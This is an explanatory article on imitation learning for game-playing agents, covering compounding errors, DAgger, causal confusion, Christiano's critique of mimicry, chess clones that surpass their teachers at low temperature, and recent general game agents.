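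Plain cloning scored about one point more than random play, so it learned something useful from the recordings, but it remained 2.5 points below the human players. The recordings may still have contained the relevant preferences. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the baseline's trouble with long plans to its short window of past observations. An agent that forgets it has already placed the water won't get as far as choosing a good photograph. Team voggite improved on the baseline partly by giving more weight to rare but important actions, which supports the earlier point that ordinary cloning gives them little weight.

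The teams that learned a reward from people's choices between clips did no better than plain cloning. KAIROS, which had won the year before with scripts, switched to a method closer to the spirit of the contest and scored −0.36. The contest was hard for such methods because the organisers retrained the finalists on a single older graphics card, with at most ten hours of human feedback for all four tasks. In 2021, the reward model built by another team, NotYourRL, picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but training on that reward didn't visibly improve the agent. The team had generated the preferences automatically, always ranking human clips above the agent's, so the model could predict well by recognising human play in general, without learning what made a good waterfall.

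Agents have become much more skilful at Minecraft since then. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) reports that AI agents completed the game by killing its dragon, without using server commands. That goal is explicit and easy to check.

Mirror made progress on the BASALT tasks. Ryu and colleagues trained a video model on 2,946 hours of Minecraft play and then on the BASALT recordings, so that it could generate images of what a person doing the task would see next. Mirror then spent five hours of game time learning which buttons to press to make the game match those images. It received no reward and no record of which buttons the people had pressed.

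| Task | Mirror | Cloned VPT | GoUp | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Animal pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

The 36% success rate on waterfalls means success in only four of 11 test worlds. Mirror still did far better than cloning on caves, which shows that video alone can convey what people are trying to do. When Ryu and colleagues also used recorded actions, success rose to 91% on caves and 45% on waterfalls. No learned method completed a pen or a house, so a written plan still worked best for the longest tasks.

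These percentages measure less than the contest's judges assessed. *BEDD* recommends that people make the final evaluation, but Ryu and colleagues used objective criteria to treat every method alike. An agent passed the waterfall task if it placed the water and had the waterfall in view at the end, even if the waterfall was ugly.

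## Why do imitators fail in situations that people never showed them?

People who record themselves building an animal pen in Minecraft rarely get trapped inside it, so an agent learns little from their recordings about how to get out. Behaviour cloning trains the agent to copy what people did in the situations they reached, but when the agent plays on its own, it can reach situations that appear in no recording.

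### How small errors add up

When a clone of a kart driver makes a mistake, it can take the kart closer to the edge of the track than any person drove. The clone has no examples from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it further out. Suppose the clone chooses a wrong action in 1% of the situations that people reach, and a race lasts 100 decisions. It would average one mistake per race if mistakes didn't affect later decisions, but it will probably average more because one mistake can lead to others.

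Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such compounding errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Let ε be the clone's error rate in the situations people reach, let T be the number of decisions, and let each decision cost at most one point. Until its first mistake, the clone does what a person would do and stays in familiar situations. The probability that it makes a mistake at some point is therefore at most εT. In the worst case it never recovers, which costs at most T points. The extra cost is then at most

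εT × T = εT²

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, this comes to 100 points, or every decision in the race. The average loss is lower because some races contain no mistakes and others go well until the first one. If the clone has an independent 1% chance of a mistake at each decision until it makes one, and gets every later decision wrong, it loses about 37 points on average.

| Decisions in the game | Recovers at once (εT) | Never recovers | Upper bound (εT²) |
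|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

A game ten times as long costs the clone that never recovers about 70 times as much.

In many games, a mistake does less damage than this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, consider how many points a mistake would lose in total if an expert took over just after it. If that number is at most u, and the clone's error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself, the clone loses at most uεT points more than the expert. With u = 5, the clone in the example loses at most 5 points. However, ordinary cloning keeps the error rate low only in situations that people reach.

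DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation) collects examples from situations the clone itself reaches. A person plays first, and the program trains a clone on the recording. The clone then plays, and the person says what they would have done in each situation it reached. The program adds these answers to the earlier examples, trains a new clone on all of them, and repeats. Finally, it keeps the clone that does best in validation.

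After enough rounds, the extra cost is about uεT, or about one point in the example if u = 1. However, ε is now the lowest error rate a single policy can achieve across all the collected situations. It may be higher than the original 1%, because the policy has to handle near-crashes as well as good driving.

### DAgger in two games

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps of data, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from an error. DAgger added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off.

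In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so the clone had no examples of how to get past one from right against it, and it sometimes got stuck there. DAgger added such positions to the training data, and the agent learned to free itself. It travelled about 3,000 units on average, much further than the clone, but the stages were roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long, so labels for the agent's own mistakes do not guarantee expert play.

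DAgger also needs an expert who remains available after the first recordings. *Playing Minecraft with Behavioural Cloning* (2020), which describes a contest entry, rejected such methods because the team had no expert to ask and the rules banned extra data. Its entry, which used plain behavioural cloning, came fifth of the ten finalists. Even when an expert player is available, it is hard for them to say how far they would have moved a joystick while the agent is steering.

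Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, used a more natural variant. A person watched the agent play, took control when it got stuck or behaved oddly, and then handed control back. The agent learned only from the person's actions. These corrections made up less than 1% of the annotated data, so the method needs little extra annotation, but it can correct only faults the person notices.

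Some situations that look normal to a person are unfamiliar to an imitator. Yue and colleagues trained their agent on compressed video, but it received uncompressed images in live play, and its predictions differed substantially between the two. The team had also shrunk the images with one program for training and another for play, which made the problem worse even though the results looked identical. Using the same program for both helped, as did randomly blurring, shifting and recolouring the training images. The fault came from how the team processed the images, so more skilled players would not have fixed it.

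### When longer games do not cost more

Ross and Bagnell's bound takes the error rate as given. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* instead asks how many recorded games a clone needs, and finds that the quadratic cost can disappear. A longer game gives the clone more chances to go wrong, but its recording also contains more examples. If the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, the clone's loss is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

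8R log(2N/δ) / n

Here n is the number of recorded games, N is the number of candidate policies, and R is the largest total reward a game can give. If only the final result counts, R is the same for short and long games, so the bound doesn't depend on length. If every decision can earn a point, R equals T and the bound grows in proportion to T.

The proof uses the share of games in which the clone departs from the expert at least once. This share depends on how many games the clone has learned from, and longer games do not raise it. In the earlier derivation, εT was an upper limit on this share. If the share stays fixed as games get longer, multiplying it by a worst-case loss of T gives a bound that grows with T rather than T².

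The result applies to behaviour cloning that maximises log-probability and uses one network throughout the game, instead of a separate policy for each step. The candidate policies must again include the expert's own.

Human play often breaks these assumptions. People vary their choices, and for an expert who does so, the loss is only guaranteed to shrink in proportion to 1/√n instead of 1/n. In the worst case, the number of recorded games needed again grows with the square of the game's length, even for methods that can question the expert. If no single action makes much difference to the final outcome, the number needed is again proportional to the game's length.

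An imitator may also be unable to reproduce what people do. Ross and colleagues' kart controller was a linear formula applied to an image of 25 by 19 pixels, so it probably couldn't have learned to match a person's steering from any number of laps. In Mario, the expert had information that the clone lacked. These limits may explain why more recordings did not help in either game, although the theory suggests that they can.

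The experiments in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* were designed to meet the assumptions. The experts were neural networks, and each clone had the same architecture as its expert. In the Atari game Beamrider and a simulated walking task, the clone's loss did not grow with the length of the run once the researchers had scaled the rewards so that longer runs did not earn more. In a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complex expert, and the loss grew.

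DAgger can also have a large advantage for reasons unrelated to length. An example from the same work is a two-step task in which the expert's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a wrong first action is easy to correct. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can learn the correction from a few games.

### Copying the brake light

A clone can also reach a low error rate by learning the wrong rule. Suppose a driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and a light on the dashboard shows whether the brake was on in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" fails only on the first frame of each braking spell and the first frame after it. That is 2 frames in 200, the same 1% error rate as before. But an agent that follows this rule never brakes, because the light is off when the agent starts driving and only braking turns it on.

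de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied this problem, which occurs when an agent relies on a sign that accompanies an action without causing it. They trained clones of computer-controlled experts on two standard control tasks and three Atari games: Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, one clone received the usual information and another also received the expert's previous action. In the Atari games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

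All the clones predicted the expert's actions in unseen recordings almost perfectly. But in actual play, the clones with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to play as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the clone given the number predicted the expert's actions better than the other clone but scored fewer points.

The same pattern appears even when nobody deliberately adds a clue. De Haan and colleagues cite results from Wang and others, who trained agents to drive in Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of where the car had just been.

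| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on unseen recordings | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied a lot, so that difference alone is weak evidence, but the same agent did better on all three driving measures. A developer who chose the agent with the lower prediction error would have chosen the worse driver. Move-matching accuracy on recorded games has the same weakness, because the agent's own moves never affect the positions it is tested on.

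### Finding out which signs matter

Hiding all history is a poor general solution because in many games an agent must remember what it has just seen. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network to play with any combination of its inputs hidden, then ran experiments to find which inputs the expert had relied on. Thirty inputs have over a billion combinations, so their method uses a limited number of trials to estimate how much each input helps.

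These trials can use the game's score or an expert's answers. With scores, the method found the right inputs for the two control tasks within tens of games. In Pong and UpNDown, it did as well as a clone that had never seen the extra number. In Enduro, it helped but did not match that clone. With expert answers, it needed far fewer questions than DAgger on the control tasks. DAgger needed hundreds for one task and tens of thousands for the other. Expert answers did not work in the Atari games.

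The method therefore needs either a willing expert or a score. Using a score reintroduces a written reward, but only to choose among policies that all learned from demonstrations. The method also works best when each input describes a separate feature of the game. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the inputs in one control task, the average reward fell from −137 to −145 with scores and from −140 to −165 with expert answers.

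Other remedies need neither an expert nor a score during training, but they apply to fewer cases. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) varies the system's starting state to work out which inputs to hide. It proves that, under certain assumptions, this method never hides an input that influenced the expert. The paper applies the method to two control tasks that are much simpler than a modern video game. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with agents that repeat their previous action. The misleading cue, the previous action, is known in advance, so the method can learn entirely from recordings.

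### Does more data solve the problem?

Yue and colleagues tested whether larger models and more recordings reduce causal confusion. They collected more than 8,300 hours of play from over 40 games, including Quake, Fortnite and Minecraft, and trained models with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The models received the screen and their own previous actions. Removing the previous actions would have prevented the models from copying them, but the team found that agents behaved more like people with them, for instance by holding a key down for several frames before switching.

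They began with a small version of the brake-light problem. A network received one signal for an obstacle, one for the brake light and three that were random noise. The team measured

c = log P(brake | obstacle, no light) − log P(brake | light, no obstacle)

A network that brakes for obstacles and ignores the light scores high. A network that gave these probabilities as 90% and 10% would score about 2.2. Deeper networks reached a good solution faster. A network with only one linear layer made no progress, even though a linear rule can solve the problem perfectly.

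Nobody can list the true causes of every action in the games the full models play, so the team used a different measure. They replaced some video frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, left the record of past actions unchanged, and calculated the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A model that merely continues its previous actions would score low. The score generally rose with model size and the amount of data, except when the models were trained on only about 30 million frames, 6% of the data in this experiment.

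This is good evidence that scale makes agents pay more attention to the screen, but weaker evidence that they attend to the right things on it. In the original driving example, the brake light is part of the picture, so an agent that braked because of the light would also react when the picture changed. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit, so a higher score does not always mean a better policy.

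The largest model played best. In a simple shooter built for testing, it hit enemies 37 more times than they hit it, compared with 21 to 28 more for the smaller models. The researchers also preferred its play in blind comparisons of videos. But a larger model may play better for many reasons, so these results don't isolate the effect of causal confusion.

More data can help only if the recordings sometimes contradict the misleading rule. In the brake-light example, this happens on the first frame each time the driver brakes, when there is an obstacle but the light is not yet on. With enough recordings, a flexible network can learn from those rare frames. If the light came on at the same moment the driver braked, the rule would be right on every frame, and adding similar recordings would not expose the mistake.

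*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a study of robot control, reports a shortcut of this second kind. Part of the network can reproduce a term in its target exactly by copying its input. This solves the imitation problem perfectly, so more data does not remove the shortcut. The study also observes that each form of causal confusion has so far needed its own fix, apart from asking an expert as in DAgger, which takes a lot of the expert's time. Nobody has shown that a fix for one form works for another. Results from video games are encouraging, but they mainly cover one form, the copying of past actions.

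More recordings also can't reveal a cause that all of them leave out. Suppose players suddenly turn round because a team-mate warned them over voice chat, but the recordings contain no sound. The clone may learn to turn at random, or to rely on something visible that often accompanies a warning. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives a condition, based on a diagram of what influences what, for when cloning can still match the expert's performance. A designer who suspects that something is missing in this way would do better to record the voice chat than to collect more silent play.

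### The robot that copies only the failures

An agent with complete data may still be unable to do what people do. In that case, Paul Christiano argues in *Against mimicry* (Arbital), its closest imitation of a person can be useless.

In his example, a person stacks some blocks successfully 95% of the time, taking about three seconds, and the pile collapses the other 5% of the time. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in almost exactly the way the person does. People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, but the person never does that.

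We can calculate which behaviour is the closest copy by assuming that people stack slowly once in a million attempts. The table gives KL(robot‖person), the KL divergence with the robot's behaviour first.

| What the robot does | Calculation | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always fails | log(1/0.05) | 3.0 |
| Fails half the time, stacks slowly half the time | 0.5 log(0.5/0.05) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.000001) | 7.7 |
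| Always stacks slowly | log(1/0.000001) | 13.8 |

The robot with the lowest possible divergence stacks the blocks only about once in 50,000 attempts. If people never stack slowly, the best imitator always fails.

Behaviour cloning uses the opposite order, KL(person‖robot), but this does not help. The divergence is infinite for every robot that never stacks quickly. If the robot could stack quickly on rare occasions, cloning would favour a robot that did so as often as possible and failed the rest of the time, because slow stacking would match almost nothing in the recordings. Christiano notes that always failing also makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person.

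The same thing could happen in a fighting game. Suppose players usually block a punch within a fifth of a second and sometimes get hit. An agent that reacts more slowly might do well by stepping back before the punch, but if people rarely do that, the agent would match them more closely by getting hit.

This conclusion depends on treating a slow success and a fast success as entirely different behaviours. The slow robot would score higher on a measure that compared only where the blocks ended up. But then someone has to decide that final position matters and speed does not, and in another game speed may be what makes an opponent seem human. Christiano doubts there is an easy and principled way to make this choice for direct imitation.

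His simplest solution is to return to maximisation. The robot could use inverse reinforcement learning to infer from the demonstrations that the person wants stacked blocks, then find its own way to stack them. Alternatively, a person could score how well the robot's actions reproduce the intended behaviour, and the robot could maximise that score. Either approach lets the robot stack slowly, but it may then exploit errors in the inferred reward or the rater's judgement.

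It also helps if people demonstrate through the agent's own controls. A person operating the slow robot remotely would have to stack slowly too, so the recordings would show a success that the robot can copy. If people can't perform the task well through those controls, Christiano suggests that another AI system could help them, for example by handling the basic movements. A further agent could then learn from what the person and that system did together.

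Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, turns this idea into a game with three players. Hugh, a person, always completes the task but tries to look like Arthur, an AI system. Arthur tries to look like Hugh, and Eva, another AI system, tries to tell them apart. If the task is stacking blocks and Hugh stacks quickly, Eva can easily identify him, so he slows down. Arthur can then copy a successful attempt, and nobody has to write a reward for the task.

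Arthur can learn from Hugh only what both can do in a similar way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur will not learn to move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, and producing demonstrations this way takes a lot of work. Game developers face a further problem because players who slow down to suit the agent are no longer showing how they normally play. The agent may then learn to complete the task but lose some of the timing that would have made it seem human.

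## Does learning from people copy their mistakes and limit an agent's strength?

A clone learns people's mistakes along with their skills. Whether it repeats those mistakes depends on how its developer uses the probabilities it has learned, and on whether the people it learned from all made the same ones.

### When mistakes cancel out

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each play the same three positions, and each position has one good move. Each player misses the good move once, and no two miss it in the same position.

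| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | wrong | good | good | good |
| Back-rank threat | good | wrong | good | good |
| Pawn ending | good | good | wrong | good |

A clone trained on these games gives the good move a probability of two-thirds in every position. If it samples its moves from these probabilities, it plays the good move two-thirds of the time, as each player does. If it always plays the most probable move, it gets all three positions right and beats everyone it learned from.

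Now suppose Ben and Cara had the same coach, who taught them the same two bad habits.

| Position | Ann | Ben | Cara | Most common move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight fork | good | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Back-rank threat | good | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Pawn ending | wrong | good | good | good |

The most common move is now good in only one position, while Ann finds two good moves. Adding games by the coach's other pupils would make the clone more confident in the bad moves.

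Frequent mistakes can still cancel out if they are scattered. Suppose a player picks a random legal move 60% of the time and otherwise plays the best one. With 30 legal moves, the best move has a probability of 42% and each of the others 2%. A clone that always plays the most probable move makes no mistakes, although the only player it learned from makes one in 58% of positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Transcendence* that a clone can surpass such a noisy player, or a group of players who each know a different part of the game.

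The result depends on a setting called the sampling temperature, τ. The clone chooses each move with a probability proportional to

π(a | s)^(1/τ)

Setting τ = 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and as τ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely move approaches 100%. If two moves have probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, the more likely one rises to 80% at τ = 0.5 and 99.9% at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a clone can't beat its best teacher at τ = 1, because its average reward is then the average of its teachers' rewards. The proof assumes unlimited data and that each teacher is equally likely to have supplied the move in any position.

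### Chess clones that beat their teachers

To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three networks on Lichess games, one each for players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. The networks received each game as a line of text, without the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against Stockfish at three levels, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass the players it learned from.

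The gain came from a small number of positions. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The estimated chance of winning rose by only about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. We would expect this if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders.

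Zhang and colleagues suggest that the effect stopped at 1500 because stronger players have more of their weaknesses in common. On their account, a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player is not a noisy version of a 2000-rated one. They found some support for this, as players varied their moves less in the datasets with higher rating limits. But they could measure this only in positions that occur often, mostly in the opening, and they had only three datasets to compare. Another possibility is that a fairly small network that isn't shown the board can't get much beyond 1500, whichever players it learns from. Zhang and colleagues also stress that removing errors is not evidence that a clone can find ideas its teachers could not.

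Maia shows a similar gain. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) puts the network trained on Lichess players rated 1100 to 1199 at about 1600 on the same site. A player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%. The 1600 figure is approximate, and a bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it, but these caveats are unlikely to account for a 500-point gap. The Maia project's documentation gives the explanation we would expect, that the network plays the average move of players at that level.

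This improvement takes no extra work and suits a developer who wants a strong agent, but it is a fault if the developer promised beginners an opponent of their own level. Choosing moves at random according to the learned probabilities restores individual blunders and makes the opponent more realistic.

### Habits that survive copying

Voting doesn't remove a habit that most players share. StarCraft professionals often click several times to give a single order, which keeps their hands moving but changes nothing in the game. In a 2019 analysis of the first matches between professionals and AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for StarCraft II, Aleksi Pietikäinen observed that AlphaStar made needless clicks too, and argued that it had learned them from recordings of people. AlphaStar was also trained extensively with reinforcement learning, but a reward for winning does little to discourage a harmless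 habit. Pietikäinen also speculated that DeepMind allowed the agent bursts of very fast play because the company could not get rid of the clicking.

A more common problem is inaction. People pause to think, read a menu or answer the phone, and the recording shows only that they pressed no buttons. For *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) collected 71,000 hours of online video from players who display their controller on screen. A model trained on all of it predicted inaction too often, so they kept only stretches in which the player was pressing something at least half the time, which left about 40,000 hours.

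Cutting out pauses has a drawback, because waiting is sometimes the right move. *Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) kept them and gave repeated actions less weight instead. More than 90% of the actions in its recordings repeat the previous one. The first action of a run counts fully in training, the second counts half, the third a quarter, and so on. A key held for five steps then counts as 1.94 actions instead of five, so training puts relatively more weight on when to press or release it.

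An agent can copy habits that make sense in the game people were playing but are useless in another. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that learned only from people playing the open-world game Genshin Impact. In Honkai: Star Rail, which has similar controls, it tried actions that the game doesn't allow, such as jumping.

The habits these projects report in clones are wasteful, not malicious like blocking team-mates or abandoning lost matches. One reason may be who supplied the recordings. The SIMA Team at Google DeepMind (2025), in *SIMA 2*, recruited and paid most of its players, then filtered out low-quality play. The choice of games matters too, because more than half of NitroGen's hours come from action role-playing games and platformers, where players usually have no team-mates. These projects therefore tell us little about what a clone would learn from unfiltered recordings of a competitive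 team game.

### Go without human games

Even if every mistake cancelled out, imitation alone would still not train an agent to look for moves that nobody plays. DeepMind's Go programs show most clearly how much this matters.

The first AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues described in 2016, began with a network trained to imitate human moves. It learned from about 30 million positions played by strong amateurs and predicted 57% of their moves. Reinforcement learning through self-play then produced a second network that won more than 80% of its games against the first. But when AlphaGo searched ahead, the imitation network was better at selecting which moves to examine. The researchers suggested this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the self-play network concentrated on one.

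AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, starting from random play and receiving a reward only for winning. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues compared it with a network of the same design that had learned from human games. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves. After three days, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

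A larger AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm but had started from human games. The match doesn't isolate the effect of the human data, because Master also relied on board features that people had designed, and the two programs had different training runs. It shows that a program can reach the top without human games, but not that starting from them permanently limits a program's strength.

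Human games would still have saved AlphaGo Zero some training. It learned ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these long capturing sequences in their first lessons.

### When rewards are rare

Go suits self-play unusually well because every game has a winner, even between two players who move at random, and a slightly better player wins slightly more often. The agent therefore gets useful information from the start of training.

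In other games, an agent that starts from random play may never receive a reward. Suppose a task takes ten steps in a row, and a random agent has a 1-in-10 chance of getting each one right. If the reward arrives only at the end, the agent receives it once in 10 billion attempts on average. A clone that gets each step right half the time succeeds once in 1,024 attempts. The clone plays poorly, but it succeeds often enough for reinforcement learning to improve it.

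The designer can also reward each step separately. The random agent then needs about ten attempts to find the first step and ten more to find the second. If it could learn a step from a single success, it would finish the task after about 100 attempts.

| Starting point | Reward | Attempts before the first complete success |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | at the end | about 10 billion |
| Clone, right half the time | at the end | about 1,000 |
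| Random play | for each step | about 100, with perfect learning |

Real agents learn much more slowly than this, but the comparison shows that either demonstrations or intermediate rewards can get an agent to the parts of a game where it can learn something.

In *Video PreTraining* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI paid people to record about 2,000 hours of Minecraft play with their key presses. They used these recordings to train a network that looks at the images before and after a moment and infers which keys the player pressed. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the result is already visible. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and the team trained an agent to imitate the labelled play. *MOBA-VL* (2026) applies the same technique to the mobile game Honor of Kings, where about 1,000 minutes of recorded play made it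 possible to label livestreams from the internet.

OpenAI's clone could gather wood and build a crafting table, which takes a skilled person under a minute. The team then trained it further with reinforcement learning, rewarding each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. People who know Minecraft well need around 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to make the pickaxe. The trained agent sometimes made one within ten minutes. An agent that started from random play, with the same rewards available, earned almost none of them.

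DreamerV3, by Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), then found diamonds without any human recordings. It learns to predict the consequences of its actions and practises using those predictions. Human data was therefore not strictly necessary, but DreamerV3's task was easier in some ways than that of OpenAI's agent. It could craft an item with a single command, while OpenAI's agent had to drag items around a menu with a mouse, and blocks broke faster than in the normal game. The designers also gave it a point for each of 12 milestones, from the first log to the diamond, and that list contains a good deal of human knowledge about how to play Minecraft.

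AlphaStar is harder to fit into this account, because StarCraft matches, like Go games, almost always have a winner. In *Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a clone on 971,000 games by players in the top 22%. The clone was better than 84% of players, which put it near the bottom of the group it had learned from. Voting had not made it stronger than those players, perhaps because small errors can add up over the thousands of actions in a StarCraft match. After reinforcement learning, AlphaStar was better than 99.8% of players.

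The researchers also trained versions without some of the human data, in a simplified setting with one map and one of the game's three factions. The version trained with no human data finished more than 1,000 Elo points below the version trained with all of it. A player 1,000 points behind would be expected to win about 0.3% of games. The training runs were short, so the gap might have narrowed with more training.

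A plausible explanation is that a StarCraft agent has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each moment, and many strategies bring no benefit until a player completes a long series of steps correctly. Two agents that start from random play can be rewarded often for winning without ever trying those strategies or learning to defend against them. An agent can learn from recordings of people that such strategies exist.

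### General game-players in 2025 and 2026

Recent agents play many games from the screen alone, and most of them start by learning from recordings of human play, partly because learning by exploration takes so much work and practice. A developer who wants one agent for a thousand commercial games can't write milestones for each, and many of the games can't run fast enough for millions of practice matches.

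| Agent | Human play used | Role of reward | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMA 2 (Google DeepMind) | most of its training data | tasks that a program can check | about twice the success rate of SIMA 1 |
| NitroGen (NVIDIA and universities) | 40,000 hours from over 1,000 games | none | up to 52% better than training from scratch on a new game |
| Game-TARS (ByteDance) | over 20,000 hours | some practice in training games | 64.5% of tasks on a Minecraft benchmark |
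| Gamer (miHoYo) | tens of thousands of hours | practice after imitation | 49.7% of attempts at seven mini-games |

SIMA 2 starts from one of Google's Gemini models. In some of its recordings, one person gave live instructions while another played, so that each instruction caused the actions that followed. After imitation, the agent practised on tasks with an automatic check, such as whether it had gathered wood. The SIMA Team reports that, in the games used for training, the agent's success rates were close to those of experienced players under the same time limits. But some limits were as short as three seconds, and people did better without them. The agent remained weaker at combat and gathering resources. SIMA 2 also doubled SIMA 1's success rate, but this doesn't measure what the reward added, since SIMA 1 was not built on Gemini.

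In a further experiment, Gemini models proposed tasks in an unfamiliar game and scored SIMA 2's attempts. The agent learned new skills this way without more human recordings. Its first stage of training had already taught it to move, use tools and follow instructions, so its behaviour was far from random at the start.

miHoYo, the studio behind Genshin Impact, announced Gamer on November 13, 2026. According to Sada (2026), in *miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games*, the agent sees five screen images per second and has no access to the game's internal data. Matsumoto (松本, 2026), in the Japanese article *miHoYo、ゲームを遊ぶAIの研究成果を公開*, describes how the team trained it. Gamer first learned from recorded play which keys to press. It then studied recordings with added explanations of what each action was for, and finally practised with reinforcement learning. In Honkai: Star Rail, it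 reached 80.0% and 83.6% of the intermediate goals in two side quests absent from its training. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol succeeded in 17.1% of the mini-game attempts, about a third of Gamer's rate. miHoYo wants to use Gamer to test whether quests still work after an update, a job in which finishing the quest matters more than seeming human.

NitroGen learns by imitation alone. Magne and colleagues left one game out of training, then trained the agent on a limited number of recordings from that game. With 30 hours of recordings, it completed up to 52% more tasks than an identical network trained only on that game. In an experiment that varied the amount of data, the average gain was 10%.

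None of these results isolates the contribution of reward. *HiSTEVE 1.0* (2026) added reward based on feedback from the game because, after imitation, its Minecraft agent was less reliable in menus, where a small slip of the cursor can spoil a long sequence of clicks. *Player-1* (2026) also learns from recorded play first, then practises in artificial games with automatic checks.

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough comparison by listing scores for HiSTEVE and OpenHA, an agent trained only on human play. Both agents started from the same vision-language model.

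| Type of Minecraft task | Human play only | Human play and reward |
|---|---|---|
| Moving and gathering | 30.1% | 46.0% |
| Menus | 32.5% | 27.2% |
| Combat | 31.9% | 39.0% |
| Average | 31.5% | 37.4% |

The agent trained with reward had a higher average but did no better in menus, the weakness HiSTEVE's developers set out to fix. The two agents also differed in their data and training methods, so the table doesn't show how much either source contributed.

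### Are people the best teachers?

Liu and colleagues used no human recordings. They had a language model write small games in Roblox, along with programs that play them. These programs can read hidden information, such as an enemy's exact position, but act only through the keyboard and mouse. A separate check discards every failed attempt. The researchers did the same for tasks in Minecraft, then trained a network called SCRIPT2PLAY by behaviour cloning on 150 hours of successful play.

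They also compared the two kinds of teacher directly by training two copies of the same network on the same 429 Minecraft tasks, one with 8.7 hours of human clips and the other with 8.7 hours of scripted play. On 136 tasks that neither had practised, the network trained on scripted play had a success rate 10 to 18 percentage points higher at every stage of training. From the second pass through the data onward, it also beat a network trained on 40 hours of human clips on the practised tasks, although the extra human data gave an advantage in menus.

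This is good evidence that human recordings are an inefficient way to teach a clearly defined task, but weaker evidence about the effect of human mistakes. The scripted recordings matched their instructions exactly and contained only successes, while the human clips came from the Video PreTraining recordings and had instructions added afterwards. Careful filtering and labelling of the human clips might close part of the gap. The method also needs a program that can check whether the agent has succeeded, so it would not help with a task such as building a beautiful waterfall.

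More hours of human play do not guarantee a stronger agent either. Liu and colleagues compared several agents on five games made with Unreal Engine and gave each agent an average score between 0 and 1.

| Agent | Training play | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours, human | 0.064 |
| Yue and colleagues' imitator | over 8,300 hours, human | 0.037 |
| GameScaling, 9 billion parameters | 1,600 hours, human | 0.361 |
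| SCRIPT2PLAY | 150 hours, scripted | 0.640 |

NitroGen was at a disadvantage because the benchmark tests whether agents follow instructions, and NitroGen can't read them. The better agents also started from models that could already interpret images and text. GameScaling (described in TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games through keyboard and mouse*, 2026) and SCRIPT2PLAY both build on Alibaba's Qwen3.5.

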